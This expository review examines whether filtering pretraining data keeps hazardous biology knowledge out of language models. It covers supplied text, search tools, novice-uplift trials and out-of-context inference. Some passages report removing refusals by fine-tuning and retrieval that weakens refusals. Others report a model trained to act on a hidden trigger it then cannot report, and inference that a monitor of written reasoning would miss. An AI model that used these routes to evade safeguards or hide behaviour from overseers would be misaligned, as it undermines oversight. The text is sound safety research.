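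Circuit breaking lowered the weakly filtered model's score on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, from 44.8 to 41.5 per cent. Its score for predicting the last word of a passage, which requires following the whole passage, hardly changed, so circuit breaking had not damaged its reading in general. But those passages are ordinary prose. Someone working on a vaccine may need the model to read the same abstracts that worry the model's developer, and a method that scrambles the processing of a subject will presumably hinder both legitimate and harmful uses. An open-book test on permitted biology would show how far the damage extends.

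Circuit breaking is also much easier to remove than filtering. Further training quickly undid it, even when the text was unrelated to biology, whereas the same training didn't improve the filtered models' scores. Each method therefore partly compensates for the other's weaknesses. But no defence the researchers tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

This makes circuit breaking most useful to a company that keeps its weights private, where users can supply text but can't retrain the model.

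### How hard the questions were

The open-book result is strong evidence that filtering doesn't remove a model's ability to find an answer in text it is given. How much more it shows depends on how hard the questions were, which is not entirely clear. O'Brien and colleagues write that they wanted questions a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract, but their instructions to Claude asked for a challenging, PhD-level question that required deep understanding and solid background knowledge even with the paper at hand.

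It seems more likely that Claude wrote questions anyone could answer by finding the right sentence than that it followed those instructions. An abstract is usually a few hundred words long, the answer had to be in it, and the models that found it were small by current standards. Language models have been able to answer such questions for years. If Claude did follow the instructions, the result is impressive, because the filtered models managed without most of the background.

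The models may not have needed to understand the sentence, because they could pick whichever option shares the most words with the abstract in the prompt. The closed-book version has no abstract to match against, so the near-chance scores there don't rule out this shortcut. Running a simple word-matching program on the same 1,000 questions would show how much of the score word matching can explain, as the longest-answer rule did for WMDP-Bio.

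Answering multiple-choice questions also requires less of a model than most real uses do. The model only has to recognise the answer among four candidates, and someone else has already chosen the question and the relevant abstract. A person carrying out a difficult project has to combine sources that use different methods, notice when one is wrong, and work out what to do next. The models in this study couldn't have attempted all of that. EleutherAI states that they don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves because they weren't fine-tuned as assistants. The researchers also trained them on passages of only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, which is shorter than most scientific papers.

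Researchers could still test how well the models combine sources, since several abstracts fit into that space. In the Ostermill example, one passage might say that the settlers arrived in the year the old bridge collapsed, and another that the bridge collapsed in 1819, so a model would need both to answer the question. Researchers could write questions like this about pairs of abstracts and see whether the filtered models fall further behind the unfiltered one than they did with a single abstract.

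Missing knowledge probably matters most for spotting errors. If a town history in the prompt misprints the founding date as 1891, a model that already knows the date may notice, but a filtered model has nothing to check it against unless something else in the passage contradicts it. The false papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for training would suit a test of this, since one version has errors that a non-expert would not notice. Putting the false abstracts in the prompt and counting how often each model accepts their claims would measure how much a filtered model depends on the quality of the supplied text.

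It is unclear whether anyone has run tests like these on a filtered model, and either result is plausible. Experts get more out of a paper than beginners do because they know which claims are routine and which are doubtful, and much of that judgement comes from other papers that a filter would have removed. By that reasoning, filtering would still offer some protection on harder tasks, even against someone who has the right documents. But the missing background is also text, so someone could supply the textbook along with the paper if the model can take in whole books at once, and a more capable model may need less of that background.

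EleutherAI has released 18 models from the project and suggests that future work fine-tune them to follow instructions. Researchers could then test planning as well. The models would still be small, so if the filtered ones failed at a long task, the researchers would have to check whether the unfiltered one could do it.

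## Evidence from models with search tools

In the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues put the passage containing the answer into the prompt. A model with a search tool has to find the relevant text itself, and a single abstract seldom answers the questions people have in a real project.

### From a query to an answer

To recover filtered knowledge through search, a model has to write a relevant query, choose among the results, interpret them, and apply them to the user's problem. Each step requires some background knowledge, which the filter may have removed.

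Before a model can search for missing knowledge, it has to recognise that the knowledge is missing. OpenAI gave the larger gpt-oss model about 4,000 short factual questions without a browser. The model answered 17 per cent correctly and 78 per cent incorrectly, leaving only about 5 per cent unanswered. The questions were general and did not focus on a filtered subject, but a model that guesses this readily may not use a search tool when it needs one.

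A model also needs suitable search terms, and it may not know them if its training data was filtered with a blocklist of technical terms, as in *Deep Ignorance*. This is probably a minor obstacle, because a plain-language query often leads to an introductory page that contains the technical terms for a second search. Specialised subjects without introductory pages would be harder to search for.

Choosing among pages may be more of a problem, since a filtered model has little knowledge of its own to check them against. If a tourist site gives 1819 for Ostermill's founding and a forum post gives 1891, the model has to go by who published each page and whether other pages agree. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), a study of how web pages affect the safety of a model's answers, doesn't test this choice, because it fixes the page in advance to isolate the page's effect once it is in the context.

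The open-book test measured the next step, understanding, but only for short abstracts and fairly easy questions.

In *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the last step, applying the pages to the problem, in ordinary models. They had three open-weight models reason about a question for varying lengths before making a single search, which always returned every document needed for the answer. All three models did worse the more they had reasoned before searching. The researchers also examined the internals of one model and found that long earlier reasoning interfered with how it processed the new documents. Putting an extra copy of the documents before the reasoning substantially reduced the problem.

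Performance also depends on how many facts a model must combine. With an ordinary search procedure, the smallest of the three models scored 35 out of 100 on questions that required two facts, 19 on those with three, and just under 10 on those with four. The score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. Some of the drop may come from failing to find the documents.

These questions were on general subjects, and the models had the background knowledge that ordinary pretraining provides. The last step could be harder for a filtered model, because it would have to look up the background as well as the facts, and then combine more pieces of information.

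### Scores with and without search

To find out whether search cancels the effect of a filter, researchers need to test a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model, each with and without search. If the filtered model catches up when both can search, search has restored what the filter removed. If both improve by the same amount, the gap remains. O'Brien and colleagues made the same four-way comparison for supplied abstracts.

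In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b with live search before its release, to estimate how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make it. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers fine-tuned the model to stop refusing and to use a web browser more effectively.

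Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, and the researchers credit most of the improvement to the browser and to the model no longer refusing questions. The lack of refusals alone could explain much of the improvement. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored about zero because it refused them all. But the researchers also report that browsing substantially improved biology scores in OpenAI's earlier work.

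Web access probably helps a filtered model answer biology questions. But the study can't show that browsing compensated for the filtering, because OpenAI had no unfiltered gpt-oss to compare it with. Browsing may have helped this model only as much as it would help any other model.

It isn't clear that filtering had left much for search to make up for. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests and whose biology data the company had not cut in the same way. They removed o4-mini's refusals too and expected it to do better at biology, but it did not. This comparison is better evidence about the effect of halving ordinary biology data than about the effect of removing hazardous documents, and two separately developed models differ in many other ways. The researchers also allow that further training on the filtered-out documents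 could make gpt-oss more capable.

In cybersecurity, browsing hardly helped. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 per cent. Most of its failures came from problems that a web page can't fix, such as mismanaging time and giving up on a promising approach too soon. If that holds more widely, search will restore missing facts much better than missing skills.

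The 4 per cent also depends on the researchers' decision to block every website they could find that published solutions to the test problems. The test could not measure problem-solving if the model could copy the solutions. OpenAI also blocked such websites in some of its biology tests and checked the browsing records for cheating. But an attacker's browser has no such blocks, so scores from these tests may understate how much search helps a user whose problem someone has already solved online.

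Comparisons between developers are even harder to interpret. In the long-form biology test, OpenAI ran its own models with browsing and three rival open-weight models without it. If a filtered model with browsing does as well as a rival without it, browsing may have made up for knowledge that the filter removed.

Search can also weaken refusals. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, most of them small, with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with web search. Retrieval improved the answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the score of Meta's Llama 3.2 rose from 2.15 to 2.95 on questions about Wikipedia articles and from 3.30 to as much as 3.68 on questions about other web pages.

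But the models also refused less often with retrieval. On one of two benchmarks of harmful requests, Google's Gemma refused 88 per cent of the time without retrieval, 63 per cent with Wikipedia, and 57 or 61 per cent with web search, depending on the search software. A version of Gemma altered to stop it refusing still refused 24 per cent of the time, so retrieval removed only part of the safeguard. Telling Gemma to consider safety before searching and answering raised its rate back to nearly 80 per cent, but in one of the web setups the same instruction had no effect on another model, Mistral.

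In a related finding, *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that the search agents tested gave harmful answers more often when they had searched, and most often when the search query was itself unsafe, with a correlation of 0.75. The pattern was weaker for prompts designed to get round refusals, since those often produced harmful answers without any search. This correlation doesn't show that searching causes the harm, because a model that is going to comply with a request may be more likely to search for it. The experiment by Yu, Stroebl and colleagues is better evidence of cause, because they switched retrieval on and off for the same models.

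Refusal rates measure willingness to help, not knowledge. They still matter for filtering because a developer may rely on refusals when a user supplies the missing text. A search tool can both supply that text and make the model less likely to refuse.

### Whether the user could search anyway

O'Brien and colleagues give a reason not to worry much about filtered models that have search tools. Anyone who can connect a model to a search tool could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. Safety researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better a person does with a model than with the other resources they already have. A filtered model that only repeats what its user could have found in the same search gives almost no uplift, however well it answers.

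This argument is convincing for a single fact, since a person who can ask a chatbot when Ostermill was founded can also look it up with a search engine. It is less convincing when the person also has to understand and apply what the search finds. A model can read dozens of pages in the time a person takes to read one, explain a paper to someone who doesn't know the vocabulary, and work out which parts apply to their problem. Filtering leaves general reading skills in place, so a filtered model might help someone get through a paper they would otherwise have given up on.

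The strength of this reply depends on the user and on how well a model can do these things for a subject it knows little about. An expert can already read the papers, so the model may only save them time. A complete beginner may not be able to tell when the model has misread a paper.

The disagreement is about a difference between success rates. Let *a* be the rate for people with the internet alone, *b* the rate for people who also have a filtered model, and *c* the rate for people who have an unfiltered model instead. O'Brien and colleagues' argument is that *b* is close to *a*. The uplift from the filtered model is *b* − *a*, and the protection that filtering gives is *c* − *b*. The two add up to the uplift from the unfiltered model:

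(*b* − *a*) + (*c* − *b*) = *c* − *a*

A trial that compares an ordinary model with the internet measures only the total of what a filtered model adds beyond the internet and what filtering prevents. If neither amount is negative, a small total means that both are small. If the total is large, further work is needed to find out how much of it would remain after filtering.

### Two studies of novices

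*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together stand in for the laboratory work of producing a virus. One group used the internet with language models blocked, while the other also had the best models available in mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who was in which group.

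The main outcome was whether participants finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial is weaker evidence of no effect than those numbers suggest, because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the data, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The language models may have made no difference or even slightly reduced the chance of success,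 but they probably didn't triple it.

There were some signs of a modest benefit from the models. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what follow-up question to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Searching involves similar steps. In one task that required choosing the right materials, the models often recommended the wrong ones. People with models placed their first orders sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order correctly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video can show careful handling.

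Hong and colleagues did not test filtering. No two models in their trial differed only in training data, so the result is evidence about the total effect, *c* − *a*, but not about how to divide it. If the total is modest for this kind of work, the argument that users could search anyway looks fairly good. But the interval is wide enough to include an effect that a developer would care about.

The results look very different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts without models for four of the benchmarks, and the novices with models beat the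 experts on three of them.

For desk work, then, a person with a search engine and a model seems to get further than one with only a search engine. But the models on their own often scored higher than the novices who used them, which suggests that much of the gain came from answers the models could already produce. Some of those answers may have depended on the kind of knowledge that a filter removes. The participants also had a research tool that searched the web for them, and the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the models' weights and how much from retrieved pages. Predicting *b* would require knowing that split.

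For one of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave all the novices the published paper behind it, so most of the searching was already done. They say the results are closer to a measure of how well novices interpret a paper, with or without a model, than of how well they find the literature. They expect that providing the paper narrowed the difference between the groups. Repeating the task with a filtered and an unfiltered model, and giving both models the paper, would be a good test of whether a filtered model can still understand the paper well enough to help people use it.

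The two studies can both be right, because a benchmark only requires a correct answer, while in a laboratory someone still has to put the answer into practice, often several times, and notice what went wrong. Both studies used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since later models and better tools could help more.

### Text that a search cannot find

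The argument that a user could search anyway also holds only if the user can find the text. Users can usually find freely available text, and O'Brien and colleagues expect retrieval to undermine filtering mainly where the information is easy to search for. Other text is scarce, paywalled, or held in a database open only to approved users, and some knowledge has never been written down.

A search tool often returns only the abstract of a paywalled paper. Abstracts were enough in the open-book test, but only because Claude had written the questions from them. The details needed to repeat the work are usually in the full paper. A user with a university login could download it and give it to the model to read. Together they would get further than either would alone, so the user's ability to search doesn't make the model's contribution small.

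Wallace and colleagues used some tests designed to cover knowledge that is hard to look up. For one, scientists with PhDs wrote down laboratory procedures they had used themselves that can't be found online, then wrote questions about what had gone wrong when someone made a mistake in a particular step. The final version has 52 procedures with three questions each. Both the released gpt-oss and the fine-tuned version did significantly better on it than the other open-weight models, though the researchers hadn't given the other models the same tools.

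No search could have returned these procedures, so the models must have worked out their answers from general laboratory knowledge, either in their weights or on related pages. But the test is meant to be a harmless stand-in for dangerous work, and a filter aimed at weapons would leave most of the knowledge needed to answer it in the training data. The test therefore doesn't show that a model can reconstruct unwritten knowledge about a subject that a filter has removed. Even after fine-tuning, gpt-oss fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

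Once a model can search, filtering probably matters most for text that was in the training corpus but is hard to find by searching, such as a page that has since gone offline, a book that the developer licensed, or a detail buried in a long document whose title gives no hint of it. Filtering matters less for text that anyone can find, and not at all for knowledge that nobody wrote down, because that was never in the corpus.

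## Fine-tuning experiments on inferring a fact from scattered clues

The other way a model can recover filtered knowledge is by inference. For example, it could work out Ostermill's founding date from a surveyor's map, a baptism record and a few dozen similar documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) devised the standard experiments on whether a language model can make such inferences from its training data.

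The researchers were motivated partly by filtering, and they give descriptions of standard laboratory work as an example of text that could hint at a deleted fact. Their experiments used harmless facts and did not filter any data. They fine-tuned finished models on thousands of small clues to a fact, none of which revealed it on its own, and then asked the models about the fact.

### Hidden facts and test questions

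Treutlein and colleagues call the ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Inductive" means that the model has to draw one conclusion from many observations in its training data.

Each experiment starts with a hidden fact, z. One random procedure, φ_T, produces training documents that depend on z, and another, φ_E, produces test questions that depend on it:

d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)  and  Q ~ φ_E(z)

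where ~ means "drawn at random from". The documents and the questions look nothing alike. If z is "City 50337 is Paris", the documents give distances between City 50337 and other cities, while the questions ask which country it is in or what people eat there. A model that had only memorised the distances could not answer, because no document mentions a country or a dish. The researchers can be sure that the documents carry information about z, because they generated them from it.

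The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. There were five tasks:

| Task | Hidden fact | Example of training data | Example of a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | What country is City 50337 in? |
| Functions | f divides by 3 and rounds down | f(19) = 6 | What function does f compute? |
| Coins | Coin A lands heads 70 per cent of the time | Coin A landed heads | What is the probability that coin A lands heads? |
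| Mixture of functions | The numbers come from either x − 1 or 3x | 76 gives 75, 45 gives 44, −19 gives −20 | Which functions could have produced these numbers? |
| Parity | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | X2 + X3 + X1 is odd | What is the value of X2? |

### Finding Paris from distances

Three distances show how the clues in the locations task work together. Sample documents in the paper put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney and 11,800 km from Santiago. The third distance, 4,700 km from Accra, is invented in the same style. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each true distance so that the model could not simply match the stated distance to a figure from pretraining. They then rounded the result to the nearest hundred, so the true distance is within 250 km of the stated one.

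Suppose there are seven candidate cities. The table gives their approximate true distances in kilometres, with a cell left blank once an earlier distance has ruled that city out.

| Candidate | Sydney (stated 16,900) | Santiago (stated 11,800) | Accra (stated 4,700) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | 16,000 | | |
| Rome | 16,300 | | |
| Madrid | 17,700 | | |
| Halifax, Canada | 16,800 | 8,700 | |
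| Brussels | 16,750 | 11,900 | 5,050 |
| London | 17,000 | 11,650 | 5,100 |
| Paris | 16,950 | 11,650 | 4,800 |

The places about 16,900 km from Sydney form a ring on the globe that crosses both western Europe and eastern Canada. New York, Rome and Madrid lie outside it. Halifax lies inside it but is much too close to Santiago. London and Brussels pass both tests and then turn out to be too far from Accra, which leaves Paris. (Lyon, which is not in the table, would still just about fit, so a longer list of candidates would need more distances.)

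A person doing this would see all three distances at once. Each training document contains only one, so whatever the model learns from it has to stay in the weights until other documents add to it.

Treutlein and colleagues replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with code numbers. They fine-tuned ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using different code numbers for each copy. They paired each hidden city with 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, since a model could otherwise recognise Paris from a few nearby towns. For each pair, they asked for both the distance and the compass direction in five different wordings, which gave 5,000 examples per hidden city. Another 45 examples compared the hidden city with itself and the other hidden cities, bringing the total to 5,045 per city and 25,225 overall. Each model went through its examples once.

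For known cities that were not in the training data but were also at least 2,000 km from the hidden city, the models' distance estimates were off by 283 km on average. The models named the hidden city correctly 56 per cent of the time, and could also pick out the right country and city from a list of close neighbours. A question about food required an extra step, from the city to its country. Given five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, the models assigned the right one an average probability of 57 per cent.

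Paris is a natural guess for any unknown city, so the 56 per cent has to be compared with how often the models would have said "Paris" anyway. To estimate this, the researchers measured how often a fine-tuned model answered "Paris" when they asked about any of the hidden cities, not just the one that was Paris. A model that always said "Paris" would do no better than this baseline. Averaged over five cities, the baseline can't exceed 20 per cent, because the probabilities of the five names in answer to one question can't add up to more than 100 per cent, and the models scored well above that. GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning would be a poor baseline because it usually declines to say what City 50337 is, so it scores close to zero and makes any fine-tuned model look good.

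For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the untrained model as the baseline, because it will usually pick a letter. It tended to choose whichever country lay in the middle of the others. So that France's position would not give it away, they listed it with other neighbours of Belgium and left Belgium out.

The baseline does not correct for a preference for famous places over less famous ones nearby. When the researchers tried Ankara as the hidden city, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after they added distances to nearby Turkish cities. They therefore used only well-known cities in the main experiment. An error of 283 km is slightly more than the distance from Paris to Brussels, so the models may have needed some help from this preference to settle on Paris. Because the five hidden cities were all famous, the preference would usually have favoured the correct answer.

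### Functions, coins and parity

In the functions task, random six-letter names stood for 19 simple functions. Each basic training example gave the output of one function for one whole number between −99 and 98. GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition for most of the simpler functions. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, although it had trained only on the forward direction. It struggled with functions that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2.

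To check whether the models only recognised functions they had often met in pretraining, the researchers ran a second set with larger numbers. The models did well even on x + 883, which can't be a common textbook example.

Success was hard to predict. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65 per cent of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so they had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but couldn't say which. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including the random names and noise, but don't know which is right.

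The coins task is similar to the log of flips in the theoretical argument. Each document reports a single flip, so one document provides almost no information about the coin. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90 per cent accuracy whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. They gave each model 1,500 examples per coin.

GPT-3.5 did better than chance at saying which side a biased coin favored, but could not tell a biased coin from a fair one. GPT-4 did well on both tasks. Neither was good at giving the exact size of the bias. When asked to choose between 0.7 and 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, whichever was true. The models trained on the 0.8 coin preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use this difference to identify which coin a model was trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. So the models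 had learned something about the size of the bias, but the researchers had to compare many models to see it, because any one model would answer 0.8 either way.

In the parity task, the hidden facts are the values of eight variables, each either 0 or 1. The documents reveal only whether the sum of four to six of these variables is odd or even. One such statement isn't enough to determine any variable's value, but several together can be. In a smaller version with three variables, suppose that A + B is odd, B + C is even and A + B + C is even. The first and third statements imply that C is 1. The second then implies that B is 1, and the first that A is 0. After 32,000 examples, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values a probability of 80 per cent on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

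In these tasks, as in the locations task, every document contains a label for the thing the model has to learn about, such as "City 50337" or the name of a coin. The researchers designed the mixture task to test whether models relied heavily on such a label as something to attach the information to. For each model they chose two functions out of five. Each document showed three inputs and outputs from one of the two, without naming the function or revealing that there were two. The model then had to identify both functions from the list of five, and a randomly chosen pair would be right one time in ten. GPT-3.5 beat its baseline but did poorly in absolute terms, even though the researchers put a blanked-out training example in the prompt to help it.

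GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers tried with both models. They left the functions task out of this comparison because of the cost. In the locations task, GPT-4 may have done better because it learned the distances more accurately, with an error of about 180 km against 280 km for GPT-3.5. In the other three tasks, GPT-4 was no better at predicting the training data but still answered more test questions correctly, which suggests an improvement in inference itself. But OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size. The researchers also tried two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on the parity task. Both beat the baseline, and the smaller one was better at stating the hidden values directly.

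### The same clues in the prompt

The models could in principle have memorized the clues and worked out the answer only when asked. To test whether this was likely, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model they had not fine-tuned, then asked it the same questions. The task should have been easier for this model because it did not have to recall the clues first.

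It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task. On locations, coins and parity it did no better than the baselines overall. Giving it 200 examples instead of 10 made little or no difference. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the hidden fact during training. If so, the reasoning is not written out anywhere, and a developer who monitors the model's written steps would see only the conclusion.

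The comparison is not entirely fair to prompting, though, because the fine-tuned models had thousands of relevant examples and the researchers made no special effort to get good results from the prompt. They also did not let the model reason in writing about the examples. Given distances to 200 cities, a model that could write out its steps would have a decent chance of finding Paris by the method in the table above. A user who had collected the clues would therefore probably do better to put them in the prompt of a model that can reason at length than to fine-tune a model on them. Inference during training is a concern for developers mainly because it can happen without anyone collecting the clues.

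### What fine-tuning changes in the model

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked inside a model to see what it learns in such experiments. They repeated the locations and functions tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. The model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers. The researchers fine-tuned the model by training a small set of added weights in one layer, then measured what those weights contributed to the lists.

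They took these measurements at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. The contributions nearly always lay along the same line. In effect, the added weights had learned one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, and added varying amounts of it to whatever the model was processing.

Instead of fine-tuning the model, the researchers then trained a single vector directly and added it only where a function's or a city's label appeared. This worked at least as well as fine-tuning on the test questions. They hypothesize that the model already has an internal representation of the concept and the machinery for answering questions about it, and that training only steers the label towards that representation. GPT-3.5, for example, could answer questions about Paris before it was fine-tuned. If the hypothesis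 is right, the 5,045 examples taught it nothing about Paris except that "City 50337" refers to it.

This probably explains a good deal, but some findings don't fit it well. The trained vectors looked very different from the obvious choice, which is the difference between the model's representations of "London" and its code number. Different training runs also produced different vectors, so there seem to be many ways to make the link. When the researchers looked up the words closest to the city vectors, they found no readable meaning.

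Their results on cities were also weak. With Tokyo as the hidden city, the method gave more than trivial accuracy only in a few middle layers. When they fine-tuned all the layers together, the model failed the test questions on both cities and functions, perhaps because it overfitted the training examples. This failure shows that whether a model makes the inference from the same clues can depend on how it is trained. It doesn't show that pretraining can't produce this kind of inference, even though pretraining also adjusts every layer.

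In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues train only the representations of new labels, using statements such as a < b and b < c. They then test the model on relations it has not seen, such as a < c. The model's other weights stay fixed, so anything it learns from this training must be stored in those representations.

The hidden fact can also be the model's own behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues introduced an experiment in which a model is trained on examples of choosing between a risky and a safe option. The

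examples always favour the same kind of option and never mention risk. According to Evans's summary, a model trained on risky choices then describes itself as "risk-loving". When Wang and colleagues repeated this on Gemma, a single vector was again enough. For a model trained to choose safely, the words closest to the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and several words for reduction in other languages.

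In a harder version, the researchers trained Gemma to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Gemma learned this almost perfectly, including on new examples, but it did worse than before the training when asked whether it had such a trigger. Betley and colleagues had got better results. So a model can behave in line with a fact without being able to state it, and testing a filtered model only with direct questions could miss this kind of knowledge.

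Risk-taking is also a general tendency, and O'Brien and colleagues suggested that tendencies are much easier to restore than particular facts. Self-description is therefore weaker evidence about the kind of knowledge that developers filter out.

### Matching examples to a description

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested inference to the best explanation, which means picking the most likely cause of an observation. A wet lawn suggests rain, but if the day was dry and there is a sprinkler, the sprinkler is more likely. They invented three chatbots: Pangolin, which always replies in German; Albatross, which answers only yes or no and is always wrong; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, with no examples of the chatbots' replies.

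In the first experiment, the researchers started a conversation with replies typical of one chatbot and then asked the model for its name. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 per cent of the time after one or more replies in German, compared with 49 per cent when it saw no replies. It failed with the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels, which were typical of Axolotl, made it less likely to give that name. GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

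The second experiment put neither the descriptions nor the examples in the prompt. The researchers further trained the GPT-4o that had learned the descriptions, in seven rounds, on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. After four rounds, about half the words in its replies began with a vowel. A model that had never seen the descriptions needed all seven rounds to reach that level. The description of Axolotl had apparently made the behaviour easier to learn.

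If the model had also inferred that it was now Axolotl, it should have identified itself as Axolotl more and more often. The rate rose at first but peaked after the second round, and by the sixth it had fallen below its starting level. The later training may have made the model forget the descriptions, or the model may never have made the inference reliably. Imran and colleagues do not determine the cause.

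The result matters for filtering because the clue and the fact came in different forms, a description in one place and examples in another, as they might in a real corpus. But the training data explicitly stated that Pangolin speaks German, so GPT-4o only had to match a German reply to one of three descriptions it had recently learned. That is a much smaller step than inferring a description that nobody wrote down.

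### From an unknown city to a filtered corpus

The label City 50337 was new to the models in these experiments, but they already knew about Paris. GPT-3.5 could answer the question about food because its pretraining data included a lot about France. A successful filter removes that background too. To imitate one, researchers would have to delete Paris and most writing about French life from the pretraining data before training the model on distances. The model might still work out where the city is, but it could not work out what people eat there, because distances don't imply a cuisine.

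Deleting some facts removes only a link between things the model has otherwise learned about. A model that has read about Ostermill's trains and restaurants, and can handle the number 1819, only needs to connect the town to the number. Similarly, if a developer has replaced a person's name with a code throughout a set of records, the model only needs to connect the code to the name. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that redacting a name or a date can fail, at least if plenty of clues remain.

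These experiments are much weaker evidence about whether a model could recover an entire subject that a developer has removed. The closest the models came to building something new was x + 883, which they had to put together from an operation and a number they already knew. They struggled with 3x + 2, which has only one more part. No task in these studies was as complex as a laboratory procedure, which has many steps in a certain order, each with its own quantities and conditions.

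The clues were also far more plentiful than they would be in practice. Each hidden city accounted for a fifth of the fine-tuning examples, whereas a few dozen documents about Ostermill in a corpus of 410 million, like O'Brien and colleagues', would make up about one document in ten million. The clues to Paris were also uniform, and a standing instruction told the model that the numbers were codes for real cities. A baptism record comes with no such instruction, and the model would have to connect it with the founding of a town without any sign that the two are related.

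Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They expect that irrelevant documents could make inference harder in pretraining, but think the greater variety of text could help. They did not test how few clues are enough, which is what a developer would most like to know. This would be fairly simple to measure by training on steadily fewer distances and steadily more ordinary text until the model can no longer name the city.

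Even when a model infers the fact, a user has to be able to trust the answer. If the model is right 56 per cent of the time and its errors vary, the user could often get the right answer by asking many times and taking the most common one. This would not correct errors that the model makes consistently, such as answering Istanbul instead of Ankara, or estimating the probability of heads as 0.8 for a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. A researcher who hid the fact can recognise these mistakes, but a user who is trying to learn it needs some other way to check the answer.

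In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues judged that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety, because those cases are much more complex than their tasks. They based this judgment on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, and today's models are far more capable. The reading list that Evans published in March 2026 includes four papers on this form of reasoning, but all are from 2024 or 2025, so they are little help in judging whether the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 has continued. Running the original tasks on a current model would be an easy way to find out, though the model would still have learned about Paris from an unfiltered corpus.

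## Tests of combining separately learned facts

Each distance to City 50337 carried little information, so the models needed thousands of them. Sometimes two statements can reveal a deleted fact. Suppose the filter removes every page that gives Ostermill's founding date but leaves a walking guide that mentions that the first settlers arrived in the year of the Peterloo massacre. An article on Peterloo, which nobody had a reason to delete, dates the massacre to 1819. In general terms, the filter has deleted "A is C" and left "A is B" and "B is C".

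The deleted statement follows by deduction from the two remaining ones, so it must be true if both premises are. Researchers call a question that requires this deduction a two-hop question, and they call B, here the massacre, the bridge entity. Most of the experiments test whether a model that can already answer a question about each premise can also answer the two-hop question.

### One pass or written steps

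A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token it writes. To answer "1819" immediately, it has to look up both facts in order during that pass, going from Ostermill to Peterloo and then from Peterloo to 1819. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that this is a problem if the model stores the first fact in its twentieth layer and the second in its tenth. The layers run in only one direction, so by the time the model has retrieved the bridge entity, Peterloo, it has already passed the layer that stores the date.

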